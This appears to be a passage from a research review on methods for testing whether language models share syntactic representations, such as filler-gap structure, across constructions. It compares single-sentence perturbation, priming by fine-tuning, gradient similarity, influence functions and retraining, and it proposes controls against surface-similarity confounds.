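Kumon and Yanaka's main result supports a shared mechanism. They rebuilt the seven constructions with a larger vocabulary and several different next words, which makes it harder for a single word to explain the result. In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads (units that carry information between positions) contributed to the prediction in all seven constructions, but not in control sentences about capital cities. These heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences. They found no common mechanism for words such as "any", which need a context such as a negative or a question, so their method doesn't always find a shared mechanism.

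They then multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences mostly improved where it was not already high, but it also improved on several other kinds of sentence, including sentences that test agreement across an intervening phrase. They suggest that the heads may track structural relations in general. If so, "filler-gap" may be too narrow a name for what the constructions share.

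They were more critical of DAS. A direction that DAS learned worked on new sentences with the same vocabulary but failed on a test set with entirely different words, while activation patching gave consistent results on both. That test set also used a different sentence template, so vocabulary may not be the only cause of the failure. The result still counts against relying on a DAS score from a single template.

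Desai and Nair ask whether a model can learn the shared structure from the amount of language a child hears. They applied DAS to a model with the design of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words, and compared main-clause questions with topicalization. These are its scores at the end of that training:

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
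| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

As in the earlier studies, scores are higher within a construction than across constructions, and matching people with people or things with things helps. The rare construction transfers to the common one better than the reverse, which is the opposite of what Desai and Nair predicted, but the difference disappears when the model trains for longer. Their four experiments include neither a control construction nor a separate no-gap test, and Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation could affect the results. Their scores rose from about 0.8 at 1 million tokens to about 3 at 10 million. Given how Pythia behaved at step 512, some of that early increase may come from next words rather than gaps.

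Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, test a more demanding prediction. English speakers accept "I know what he looked down and saw" but find "I know what he hates art and loves" odd, although both have a gap after the second of two joined verb phrases. To measure how strongly a model expects the gap, they combine four surprisals:

licensing = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(. | what) − S(. | that)]

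The first bracket measures how much more surprising an object becomes when the sentence contains "what" instead of "that", and the second measures the same for a full stop. This subtraction has much the same purpose as baselined transfer, because it cancels out the effect of a word being likely everywhere. Across 25 models, the correlation between licensing and people's acceptability ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

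Boguraev and Mahowald then trained DAS on plain questions such as "I saw what she got" and tested it on 33 kinds of joined verb phrase in three of the models. It worked better where the model's licensing score was higher. Overlap in next words can't easily explain this, because acceptable and unacceptable sentences have the same possible continuations. But some correlation was to be expected, since swapping activations between a "what" sentence and a "that" sentence can't do much if the model treats the two alike. Because DAS can produce an effect from almost any labels, they also trained a second intervention each time with the labels reversed and subtracted its score.

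The evidence is weaker across languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained DAS on filler-gap sentences in one of seven languages and tested it on the others. With the original next words, transfer beat a control with random labels in all 12 combinations of model and sentence position. With new next words, such as a comma instead of a full stop in English, transfer beat the control in only 4 of the 12, even though the German and Dutch versions kept one of the two original words. Number agreement still passed in all 12. They attribute the weaker filler-gap result to the small number of languages and to the way they normalised the scores, but one would also expect it if part of the original effect had depended on particular words.

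### A checklist of controls

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with random weights | Transfer caused by the model's design or by exact shared tokens alone | Anything the model learned, including associations between words |
| An early checkpoint | Mistaking learned word overlap for structure, if the pattern is already there | Structure and word knowledge that develop together |
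| An unrelated construction, such as agreement | Damage that spreads to every sentence | Shared next words |
| An unrelated construction with the same next words | A general shift from, say, full stops to pronouns | Next words that this control lacks, such as "was" |
| Different critical words in training and testing | Direct transfer through the output weights of the trained words | Transfer between similar words, such as two pronouns |
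| A nearly identical sentence without a gap, subtracted | Most effects of the next words and the shared context | The filler word, and greater sensitivity of gap sentences |
| Unrelated training, tested on gap and no-gap sentences | Greater sensitivity of gap sentences to any training | Real connections between the control and the gap sentences |
| A different type of filler, such as "the boy" for "who" | Transfer through the filler word | Other features common to the two constructions |
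| New vocabulary and a new template | Results that hold for only one set of sentences | Shortcuts that work in both sets |
| Random or reversed labels (for DAS) | Effects that DAS can produce from almost any labels | Dependence on the particular next words |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | Broad damage to the model | Damage to rare constructions |

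## When surface similarity produces the same result

Training on sentence A may change a model's predictions for sentence B even if the model doesn't represent the linguistic property they share. Sentences of the same type usually also share words, word pairs and plausible topics, and any of these might cause the change. Computational linguists debated this in 2019 and 2020, about an earlier version of the method that trained on 20 sentences instead of one.

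### Priming a model by training it

Psycholinguists study how people represent sentences by using priming, the tendency to reuse or expect a structure one has just encountered. After "The boy threw the ball to the dog", people are more likely to expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". The two sentences about the lawyer have the same meaning and almost the same words, so the difference must come from their structure.

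Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, applied this reasoning to language models. They continued training a model on a few sentences with one structure and measured how far its surprisal fell on sentences with another. Their 75 models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The models had between 100 and 1,600 units per layer and had learned from 2, 10 or 20 million tokens. The study compared seven structures:

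| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative clause | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country |
| Reduced object relative | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country |
| Passive relative | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country |
| Reduced passive relative | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country |
| Subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings |
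| Coordination, same words as the first four | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country |
| Coordination, same words as the subject relative | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings |

Prasad and colleagues adapted each model to 20 sentences of one structure and tested it on 50 sentences of each structure. The training and test sentences shared only function words, such as "that" and "by", and a few modifiers. Optional adjectives and adverbs shifted the word positions slightly, so a model could not succeed by learning, for example, that the third word is always "that".

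They noticed that surprisal fell further for sentences that had been more surprising to begin with. An unusual structure could therefore seem closely related to everything. They removed this effect with a regression:

adaptation effect = fall in surprisal − b × (surprisal before − average surprisal before)

Here b is the slope of the line that predicts how much surprisal falls, given its starting value. Suppose b is 0.15, and surprisal falls by 0.9 for a structure that started 2 above the average and by 0.7 for one that started at the average. The corrected effects are 0.6 and 0.7, so the order reverses.

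The corrected effects grouped the sentences much as a linguist would. For all seven structures, adaptation helped most with new sentences of the same structure. Models adapted to one kind of relative clause improved more on other kinds than on coordination sentences with the same content words. Among object and passive relatives, adaptation also carried over more between sentences if both were passive, or if both left out "that".

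Prasad and colleagues then repeated the test on untrained models. They divided the average effect within a group by the average effect outside it, because a trained model changes less than an untrained one in response to 20 sentences. The ratio was above 1 even in the untrained models, so function words alone produced some grouping. Training strengthened the grouping of relative clauses of the same type, and of those that agreed in keeping or dropping "that", but it made no difference to the grouping of relative clauses as a whole. Relative clauses share a gap but no function word. Untrained models probably grouped them anyway because every coordination sentence contained "and" while no relative clause did.

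The most important result for a general representation of gaps had therefore failed its control in the original study. Another check was also negative, because the models with the more similar representations were not significantly better at verb agreement after object relatives. A model that treats object relatives like other relative clauses should be able to apply what it learns about agreement in one kind to the other.

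### The same result without syntax

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, asked whether a model without syntax could pass the main test. They used n-gram models, which counted sequences of up to four words and used those counts to predict each word from at most the three before it. Such a model can learn that "the" often follows "that", but it can't represent one clause inside another. The counts give recent sentences no extra weight, so adding 20 sentences to a large corpus would barely change the model's predictions. Kodner and Gupta therefore trained 20 models on small corpora.

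For six of the seven structures, the n-gram models improved more on new sentences with the same structure than on sentences with other structures, though one of these differences, for a type of coordination, was not statistically significant. For the seventh structure, the unreduced passive relative, the difference was significant in the opposite direction.

Their second baseline used the same LSTMs as Prasad and colleagues but shuffled the words within each of the 20 training sentences, leaving the test sentences intact. For six of the seven structures, the models again improved more on the structure they were trained on than on the others. A shuffled passive relative clause still contains "was" and "by", and a shuffled coordination sentence still contains "and". The content words may also matter, even though they differed between training and testing. Prasad and colleagues had required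 the sentences to make sense, so the nouns and verbs that suit a given structure may be similar.

These LSTMs had already learned from ordinary text and may have known a good deal of syntax. Only the 20 sentences used to train them further lacked it. The experiment therefore leaves open what the LSTMs represent, but it shows that the test can give a positive result when the training examples have no syntactic structure.

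The baselines reproduced only part of the result, and their effects were smaller than those of the normally adapted LSTMs. In the comparison between relative clauses and coordination, the n-gram models showed the expected pattern only after adapting to coordination, and the LSTMs with shuffled sentences only after adapting to relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta suggest that word order and word similarity together produced the larger effect in the original study. This is plausible, but they had no baseline that combined the two. Their objection still holds, because the original study set no minimum size for a meaningful effect, and a model without syntax could have met its criterion.

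Later work with LSTMs gives more reason to suspect surface resemblance. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, added clefts to a model's training data. The model then handled sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy" worse in one respect, becoming less sensitive to where a gap is allowed. They attribute this kind of decline to constructions that look alike but differ in structure.

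### Which of these objections perturbation answers

Rozner and Shain describe perturbation as, to their knowledge, the first method to ground representation in its effect on learning. This claim is too broad, since Prasad and colleagues had already defined the similarity of two structures by how training on one affects the other. Rozner and Shain cite neither Prasad and colleagues nor Kodner and Gupta. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) had also already trained models on single sentences. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, they updated models on one sentence, such as "A girl bought a guy a coffee", then measured the probability of sentences that shared none of its words and had either the same structure or the alternative one. Perturbation adds the deliberately wrong word, the margin, and the controls that these make possible.

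The untrained model is the weakest of those controls against this objection. Kodner and Gupta's baselines were both trained on text, whereas an untrained model has learned neither syntax nor that "the" often follows "that". Its failure therefore can't show which of the two a trained model is using. An early checkpoint, such as Pythia's at step 512, comes closer to separating them.

The margin helps more, for the same reason as in the comparison with Matelsky and colleagues. Prasad and colleagues averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, so a familiar word pair anywhere in it could contribute.

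Subtracting transfer to a nearly identical sentence without a gap is an even stronger control, because the n-gram model that Kodner and Gupta used then shows no transfer. For example, a four-word n-gram model predicts the next word after both "Who the man liked" and "That the man liked" from the same three words, "the man liked". Training on an example therefore changes its predictions for both sentences by the same amount, so baselined transfer is zero. The same is true of the other constructions in the dataset, where the sentences of a pair differ only before the last three words.

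A model that ignored word order would not fail so clearly, because subtraction does not remove the filler's effect. The model could pass by associating "him" with the presence of "who" anywhere in the sentence.

Kodner and Gupta's shuffled sentences suggest a direct test, which Rozner and Shain did not run. A researcher would train the model on a shuffled example such as "know the who man I liked" [. → him], in several random orders, and measure baselined transfer to intact sentences. If most of the transfer remained, the presence of "who" would be enough to explain it. If the transfer disappeared, that would indicate that word order matters, provided that training had worked equally well in both cases. Shuffled text is unusual input, so the researcher should adjust the learning rate until the margin of the training example rises as much as it does with the intact sentence. To preserve the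 immediate context of the prediction, a milder version would shuffle only the words before "the man liked".

The shuffling test would be less informative for word senses. People can often tell which "apple" a sentence is about from an unordered list of its words, so transfer that persists after shuffling is compatible with a real category of senses. But the transfer could also come from topic, which shuffling doesn't remove. For word endings, Rozner and Shain effectively ran a stricter test by deleting the context, and single-token words still separated almost perfectly, so that result doesn't require knowledge of sentence structure.

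An n-gram baseline is most useful in experiments without a matched partner sentence. The researcher adds the altered training sentence to the corpus a few times, recounts the n-grams, and computes every test item's margin before and after. Transfer concentrated among sentences with the same neighbouring words suggests that the baseline will do well. The baseline's score is the minimum the language model should beat, and it addresses the complaint about effect sizes better than a p-value does.

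Word overlap can also strengthen an effect that is partly structural. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven language models a sentence to read and then the start of another to complete, without changing any weights. The models reused the first sentence's structure more often when the second began with a noun from the first. If training behaves similarly, a large effect between sentences that share words may be evidence of a structural effect but overstate its size. The safest estimate comes from pairs without this overlap.

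### Spread from improbable words

Priming is stronger when the first sentence is unexpected. English speakers more often say "gave the judge a book" than "gave a book to the judge", so reading the less usual version changes their expectations more. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models on one sentence. They attribute it to worse predictions producing larger gradients and hence larger updates. Training on a sentence could therefore affect many others because the sentence was surprising, regardless of what it has in common with them.

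Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this spread for 1,320 short texts. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician", in a setting that ranged from plain fact to random words. They inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training, as one of eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Then they tested the keyword in other contexts with the same theme:

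priming score = average of (probability of keyword after training / probability before)

A model that learned from a text linking vermilion with joy also began to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand and polluted water. The effect was much weaker in contexts with a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

The probability of the keyword in its own text was the best predictor of this spread among eight measurements made before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 spread to other contexts, while more probable ones hardly did. The relationship held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama, and appeared after only three presentations of a text.

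To test whether low probability causes the spread, Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts so that intermediate statements led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in the other two models, while the models still learned the original text. Part of this fall is expected, because the researchers had chosen the 48 texts with the most spread, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But the rewriting reduced the spread more than two other ways of expanding the texts did, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

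Perturbation is probably less vulnerable. In ordinary training, the push towards a word fades as the model learns it, so a word that starts out improbable receives a larger push in total. With Rozner and Shain's loss, the push stays constant, at least when both words are single tokens. The probability of "glam" will also be far below 0.001 in almost any sentence, so the items all fall below Sun and colleagues' threshold.

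This doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows why the spread occurs. If the spread depended only on how much the model had to learn, the texts it learned most strongly should spread most. Sun and colleagues found this link during the first five training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Some other property of surprising contexts may be involved, and it could affect perturbation too.

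They also found that how much the effect spreads depends on which weight changes one keeps. When they discarded the largest 8% of the changes, PaLM-2 still learned the texts, but its median priming score fell by 96%. Since a model can learn an example without the effect spreading much, low transfer is poor evidence that two sentences share no representation, even if training clearly worked on the first.

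For a false category to appear, the probabilities would have to differ between the classes. Suppose that the model finds "duck" more surprising in animal sentences than in food sentences, and that surprise doubles both how much a sentence affects others and how much others affect it. In this invented grid, the senses have no other influence on transfer:

| Trained on | Tested on animal | Tested on food |
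|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4 | 2 |
| Food | 2 | 1 |

Transfer averages 2.5 within a sense and 2 between senses, which could be mistaken for weak evidence of two categories. The AUC is 0.5, which correctly shows no separation in this case. If the two influences added instead of multiplying, the averages would also be equal. A sign of this false result is a grid with one bright block, where the class outside the block affects its own members less than it affects the class inside it. Real categories should usually produce two blocks.

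Surface similarity is harder to rule out in studies that train on only one class, because they have no second block to compare. The filler-gap experiment trains the model on gap sentences but not on their partners, so it needed a separate correction for the greater sensitivity of gap sentences.

The remedy is to extend Prasad and colleagues' regression to both sentences:

transfer = a + b₁m + b₂m′ + b₃mm′ + c × same class

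Here m and m′ are the margins of the training and test items in the original model, and "same class" is 1 or 0. The coefficient c estimates how much transfer the class explains after accounting for the starting margins. The term mm′ is needed because the two influences multiply in the example above. Regression can also remove part of the class effect, since a category may itself make a word improbable. It helps to repeat the comparison on pairs of sentences with nearly equal margins, or to reword a training sentence, as Sun and colleagues did, so that "duck" becomes more expected but keeps the same sense.

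### Form and content in gradients

A recent result about gradients is harder to dismiss, because transfer after a small step of plain gradient descent is proportional to the inner product of two gradients. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked what makes such gradients similar. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks (trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and computer code) in seven answer formats. Two formats used true/false or yes/no, four used a choice among labelled options, and one used JSON, a notation for structured data. This made 35 datasets, any two of which could share a task, a type of format, both or neither.

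For 64 examples per dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and compared gradients by cosine similarity. Because single examples are noisy, they corrected the average for how well the examples in each dataset agreed among themselves:

alignment(A, B) = average cosine between A and B / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

If the average cosine is 0.04 between two datasets and 0.1 within each, the alignment is 0.4. Alignment was about 0.4 for different tasks with the same type of format, but about 0 for the same task in different types of format, no higher than for datasets with nothing in common. The pattern held in eight models from four families and from the earliest training checkpoints onwards. Direct overlap between answer words in the vocabulary can't explain the pattern, because Kim and colleagues left out the input and output word tables.

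In perturbation, the form of the change a remapping makes is the equivalent of an answer format. One remapping might replace a full stop with a pronoun, and another might remove "-er" from an adjective. If gradients mainly reflect this form, training on one change could affect every other change of the same form and little else.

Surface similarity is a more serious problem when form varies with the category. Every remapping in the word-sense experiment has the same form, [duck → glam], so form can raise transfer across all of them but can't separate the animals from the food. With word endings, form and category coincide, since one class turns a comparative into an adjective and the other turns a noun into a verb. The filler-gap constructions are in between, because some pairs replace the same kind of word and others don't.

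Margins also remove some of what Kim and colleagues measured, because their loss rewards the whole answer, including its format. If both candidates in a margin have the same format, a change that favours that format raises both and mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel out for [. → him], because the two candidates are different kinds of token.

The near-zero alignment was also found for tasks, which are much broader than a word sense. When Kim and colleagues compared school mathematics in two formats, they averaged over all 4,096 pairs of examples, at most 64 of which could involve the same question. Two sentences about apple orchards may have much more similar gradients than two arbitrary mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that five question-answering benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about language in general.

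The best test is to copy their design and cross form with category. For a model trained on "I know who the man liked" [. → him], the test items might be:

| Test item | Has a gap | Same form of change |
|---|---|---|
| I wonder who the nurse saw [. → him] | yes | yes |
| Who the nurse saw [was → it] | yes | no |
| Once some man ran [. → him] | no | yes |
| The boy near the nurse [is → are] | no | no |

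If the model represents gaps, embedded questions should transfer more to pseudoclefts like "Who the nurse saw" than to sentences like "Once some man ran", whereas if it is sensitive to form, the reverse should hold. Rozner and Shain's results already favour gaps. Late in Pythia's training, embedded questions affect pseudoclefts, where the words that change are different, but barely affect sentences like "Once some man ran", where those words can be the same. Kim and colleagues' finding for answer formats therefore doesn't extend straightforwardly to these minimal pairs. The comparison is incomplete, however, because the pseudocleft also contains "who" and the other sentence doesn't. A fully crossed design would use several forms for each category and compare categories only within a form.

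Word senses need a different test, one that varies the style of the whole sentence separately from the sense. If Wikipedia mostly mentions the chemical "mole" in definitions and the spy in plot summaries, an intervention could transfer between sentences of similar style and still match the sense labels. A researcher could check by writing definitions and short narratives for both senses, then testing whether an intervention learned from a definition of the chemical unit has more effect on a story about chemistry or on a definition of a spy.

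## Checking the result against larger training sets and retraining

A single training sentence has a topic, a style and particular words, any of which may affect the result as much as its grammar does. Averaging over hundreds of sentences reduces the effect of topic, style and wording. Retraining a model on a changed corpus can show whether one kind of sentence helped the model learn another, whereas perturbation shows only how an already trained model responds to new training.

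### A thousand pairs for each grammatical rule

BLiMP is a benchmark of 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 sentence pairs that test one narrow rule. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything". In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each paradigm and measured the change in accuracy on all 67. They call the resulting grid a task space.

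Ordinary fine-tuning on the grammatical sentences would teach the model too much at once, since almost every English sentence also contains subject-verb agreement. Weber and colleagues therefore subtract one gradient from another:

gradient differential = gradient for grammatical sentences − gradient for ungrammatical sentences

Whatever the two sentences have in common should mostly cancel. The method then updates only the weights for which the difference is larger than 0.001. On average, these are 5% of all weights and account for 81% of the total gradient. Updating only these weights raised BLiMP accuracy at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning and hardly affected perplexity on Wikipedia text.

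The gradient differential has nearly the same form as the gradient in perturbation, which also makes one string more likely and another less likely. But Weber and colleagues make the correct sentence more likely, and they average over 850 pairs. They also use plain gradient descent, so that Adam's running averages don't interfere, and make at most 20 updates.

Their three models had 27, 70 and 203 million weights. In all three, the cosine similarity of two paradigms' gradient differentials correlated with transfer between them at about 0.7. This supports the earlier derivation of transfer from gradient products, though a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation. A closer match was unlikely, because accuracy after as many as 20 updates is a much cruder measure than the margin after one. Updating the same weights mattered less than updating them in the same direction,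 since the overlap between the sets of updated weights correlated with transfer at only 0.39 in the largest model.

Two measures of shared vocabulary had much weaker correlations, about 0.13 to 0.17. The correlation for belonging to the same broader phenomenon, such as agreement or binding (the rules for words like "herself"), reached 0.33 in the largest model. Shared words therefore can't explain most of the transfer. Shared sentence patterns might explain it, because BLiMP generates its training and test pairs from the same templates, and the form of an example can strongly affect its gradient.

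The average transfer within a phenomenon also varied a great deal:

| Phenomenon | 27M model | 203M model | Standard deviation, 203M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement ("this mouse") | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Binding | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Filler-gap sentences | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Irregular forms | −0.42 | −0.97 | 0.05 |

A value of 1 means that fine-tuning corrected every remaining error, and −1 means that it made every correct answer wrong. The filler-gap average is close to zero because some paradigms improve results on one another and others make them much worse. One likely reason is that "who" is correct in some of these paradigms and "that" in others. A model that learned only to prefer "who" would improve on the first kind and get worse on the second. These results are weaker evidence for a general representation of gaps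 than Rozner and Shain found in Pythia, but the models are smaller and the sentences differ.

The scale also exaggerates small changes when accuracy is already high. Weber and colleagues held out 150 pairs per paradigm for testing, so a model that starts at 98% makes only three errors, and correcting one of them counts as a transfer of 0.33. Perturbation avoids this problem because it damages a correct prediction and measures the result on a log scale.

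### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a model would have differed if one sentence had been missing from its training corpus. In the ideal case, training ends where the average gradient over the whole corpus is zero. Individual sentences still have gradients at that point, but these cancel out. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Choose a number that describes the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a set of sentence pairs, and compute its gradient, q.
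2. Compute the gradient g of the ordinary training loss for one sentence in the corpus.
3. Work out how far the weights would move without that sentence. Removing one of N sentences leaves the other gradients out of balance by g/N. The movement that restores the balance is H⁻¹g/N, where H, the Hessian, records how fast each weight's gradient changes as any weight moves.
4. Multiply this movement by q to predict the change in behaviour:

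influence = (1/N) q · H⁻¹g

If the chosen number is a loss, a positive result means the loss would have been higher without the sentence, so the sentence supported the behaviour.

In a toy model with two weights, where g is (2, 1) and q is (2, 3), the product without H is 4 + 3 = 7. If the gradient for the first weight changes at a rate of 4 and the gradient for the second at a rate of 1, dividing by these rates gives contributions of 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The first weight counts for less because a smaller movement is enough to bring its gradient back to zero.

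Leaving out H gives the inner product that approximates transfer after one small step of plain gradient descent. Influence functions and perturbation are therefore closely related, but an influence function also accounts for how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains each weight.

The calculation is only approximate for real language models. A model with 67 million weights has a Hessian with more than four quadrillion entries, so researchers use much smaller substitutes. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists more fundamental problems: training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, retraining with different random choices can change the result, and removing one sentence may change nothing if another has the same effect.

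Influence rankings also depend on the scoring method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Rankings agreed moderately between methods using the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but agreement between methods using different kinds was low and depended on the task. An influence ranking therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the same calculation.

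### Removing the evidence and training again

Linguists had already used retraining to study what models learn from. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models trained on the rest still handled the construction because they had learned from related ones. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training*, removed direct examples of a range of BLiMP phenomena and found that models could still learn them. These experiments show that other sentences must help, but researchers have to guess which ones.

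In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to choose the sentences. They trained five models, each with 67 million weights and a different random initialization, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 phenomena, they ranked every training sentence by its influence on several hundred BLiMP pairs. They used hand-written rules to discard sentences that contain the phenomenon itself, and called the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences indirect evidence for that phenomenon.

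In one phenomenon, for example, "themselves" must agree with a subject that contains a relative clause. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supports this rule but has no relative clause.

Dai and colleagues then removed the 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again from the same starting weights and in the same order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 whose words best matched the BLiMP pairs. These are some of the accuracies on BLiMP pairs that they had not used for the ranking:

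| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without best word matches | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular plurals, verb agreement | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Binding across clauses | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 61.7 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

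Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

The largest losses are hard to interpret as lost knowledge. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 6.3% ranks the ungrammatical sentence higher in about 94% of pairs. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for weakly learned phenomena, the removal may only have shifted the model's preferences about BLiMP's templates. Five of the 15 phenomena ended below 50%. Without them the median additional loss is about 9 points, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

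The effect was also fairly specific. Removing a phenomenon's own evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3. Agreement without an adjective ("this mouse") and with one ("this upset child") shared 38% of their evidence, and removing the evidence for either one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

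Phenomena in the same BLiMP category shared 11.7% of their evidence on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena in different categories and about 2.5% expected for two random sets of this size. Clustering the phenomena by this overlap recovered three of the five categories that had more than one member: determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement and binding. It didn't recover the categories for quantifiers or for words like "ever" that need a suitable context, and it grouped one phenomenon involving negation with "there" sentences such as "There aren't many lights".

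This is good evidence that gradients can reveal relations between grammatical rules that matter for learning, which is close to what Rozner and Shain assume. It doesn't confirm their results, because the 15 phenomena include neither word senses nor the seven filler-gap constructions. To test those constructions, a researcher could remove the sentences that most influence embedded questions, but keep any pseudoclefts, and see whether a retrained model handles pseudoclefts worse. Performance on pseudoclefts should fall more than it does after removing random sentences, and more than performance on similar sentences without a gap.

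Which evidence counts as indirect also depends on the quality of the filters. Some filters cover only the words in BLiMP, so "those products" counts as indirect evidence for determiner-noun agreement merely because BLiMP does not include "products". Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the evidence by hand.

### What makes a sentence influential

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions where they had evidence of which sentences taught the model a property. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without, for example, the sentences containing reflexives such as "himself". They kept only the test pairs that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the property. Their models learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and these are the best results of three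 influence methods for the largest corpus:

| Property | Share of the top ten that contain it |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | up to 86% |
| Limits on moving question words | up to 51% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a suitable context | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | up to 35% |

Most of the other influential sentences for the grammatical properties were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself", because both contain a pronoun that matches the subject. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that most influential sentences lack the phenomenon.

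The same explanation could apply to perturbation. If training on one sentence affects another, the two may share only part of a construction, such as a matching pronoun. A researcher who wants to claim that the effect depends on the whole construction should also test sentences that contain only that part.

A simple search for shared words found reflexive sentences perfectly, because each contains one of a few words. Yet Dai and colleagues found that removing training sentences chosen by shared words usually did little harm. A sentence can therefore contain a property without being important for learning it, so the two tests can give different results without either being wrong.

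Of the three influence methods, the one without the curvature correction was consistently the weakest. It is also the most similar to perturbation's gradient product, so high transfer may not reflect how the model learned a category. However, Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed for each corpus size and compressed the gradients in all three methods.

### What each method costs and shows

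| Method | Data used | Reported computing | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-example perturbation | One altered sentence per run | 15 minutes on one GPU for a filler-gap experiment on one checkpoint | Whether an error spreads between sentences in a trained model |
| Task space | 850 pairs per paradigm | At most 20 updates for each of 67 paradigms | Whether learning one rule helps or harms another on average |
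| Influence functions | Every training sentence | 190 GPU-hours for five models and 15 phenomena | Which sentences probably supported a behaviour |
| Retraining | The corpus with a group of sentences removed | About 5,700 GPU-hours for 275 models | Whether that group mattered for learning |

The two lower figures come from Dai and colleagues, who used faster GPUs for retraining than for influence scores. Their training runs took a median of 23 hours each. A minimal test of one phenomenon needs three runs (the full corpus, the corpus without the evidence, and the corpus without random sentences), or about 70 GPU-hours. That is practical for a model of 67 million weights, but Pythia 1.4B would need far more compute because it has about 20 times as many weights and a much larger corpus.

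A sensible order is to use perturbation to find a few promising relations, test these again with many training sentences, and retrain only small models to test the most important ones. Small models are an imperfect guide to larger ones. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects both in correlated ways, but also that larger models rely on sentences with less similar wording.

Retraining and perturbation can disagree without either result being wrong. A model might learn questions and relative clauses from separate sentences and later process them with the same structure. Perturbation would then show transfer between them, even though removing the questions from the corpus would not have harmed the model's handling of relative clauses.

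### Whether anyone has repeated the experiment

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of one-example perturbation or a later study that uses it. The evidence for the method itself therefore comes from one paper and, for filler-gap sentences, from one model.

Studies with more training data offer parallels, including one on garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on one of three garden-path constructions and using their surprisal to predict how much all three slow human readers. After fine-tuning on sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", the predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for sentences like "The man knew the answer was wrong" and from 18.1 to 48.9 milliseconds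 for sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran away". The model evidently learned something that applies beyond one construction, but it might have become more sensitive to unexpected words in general. Comparing it only with the original model can't rule this out.

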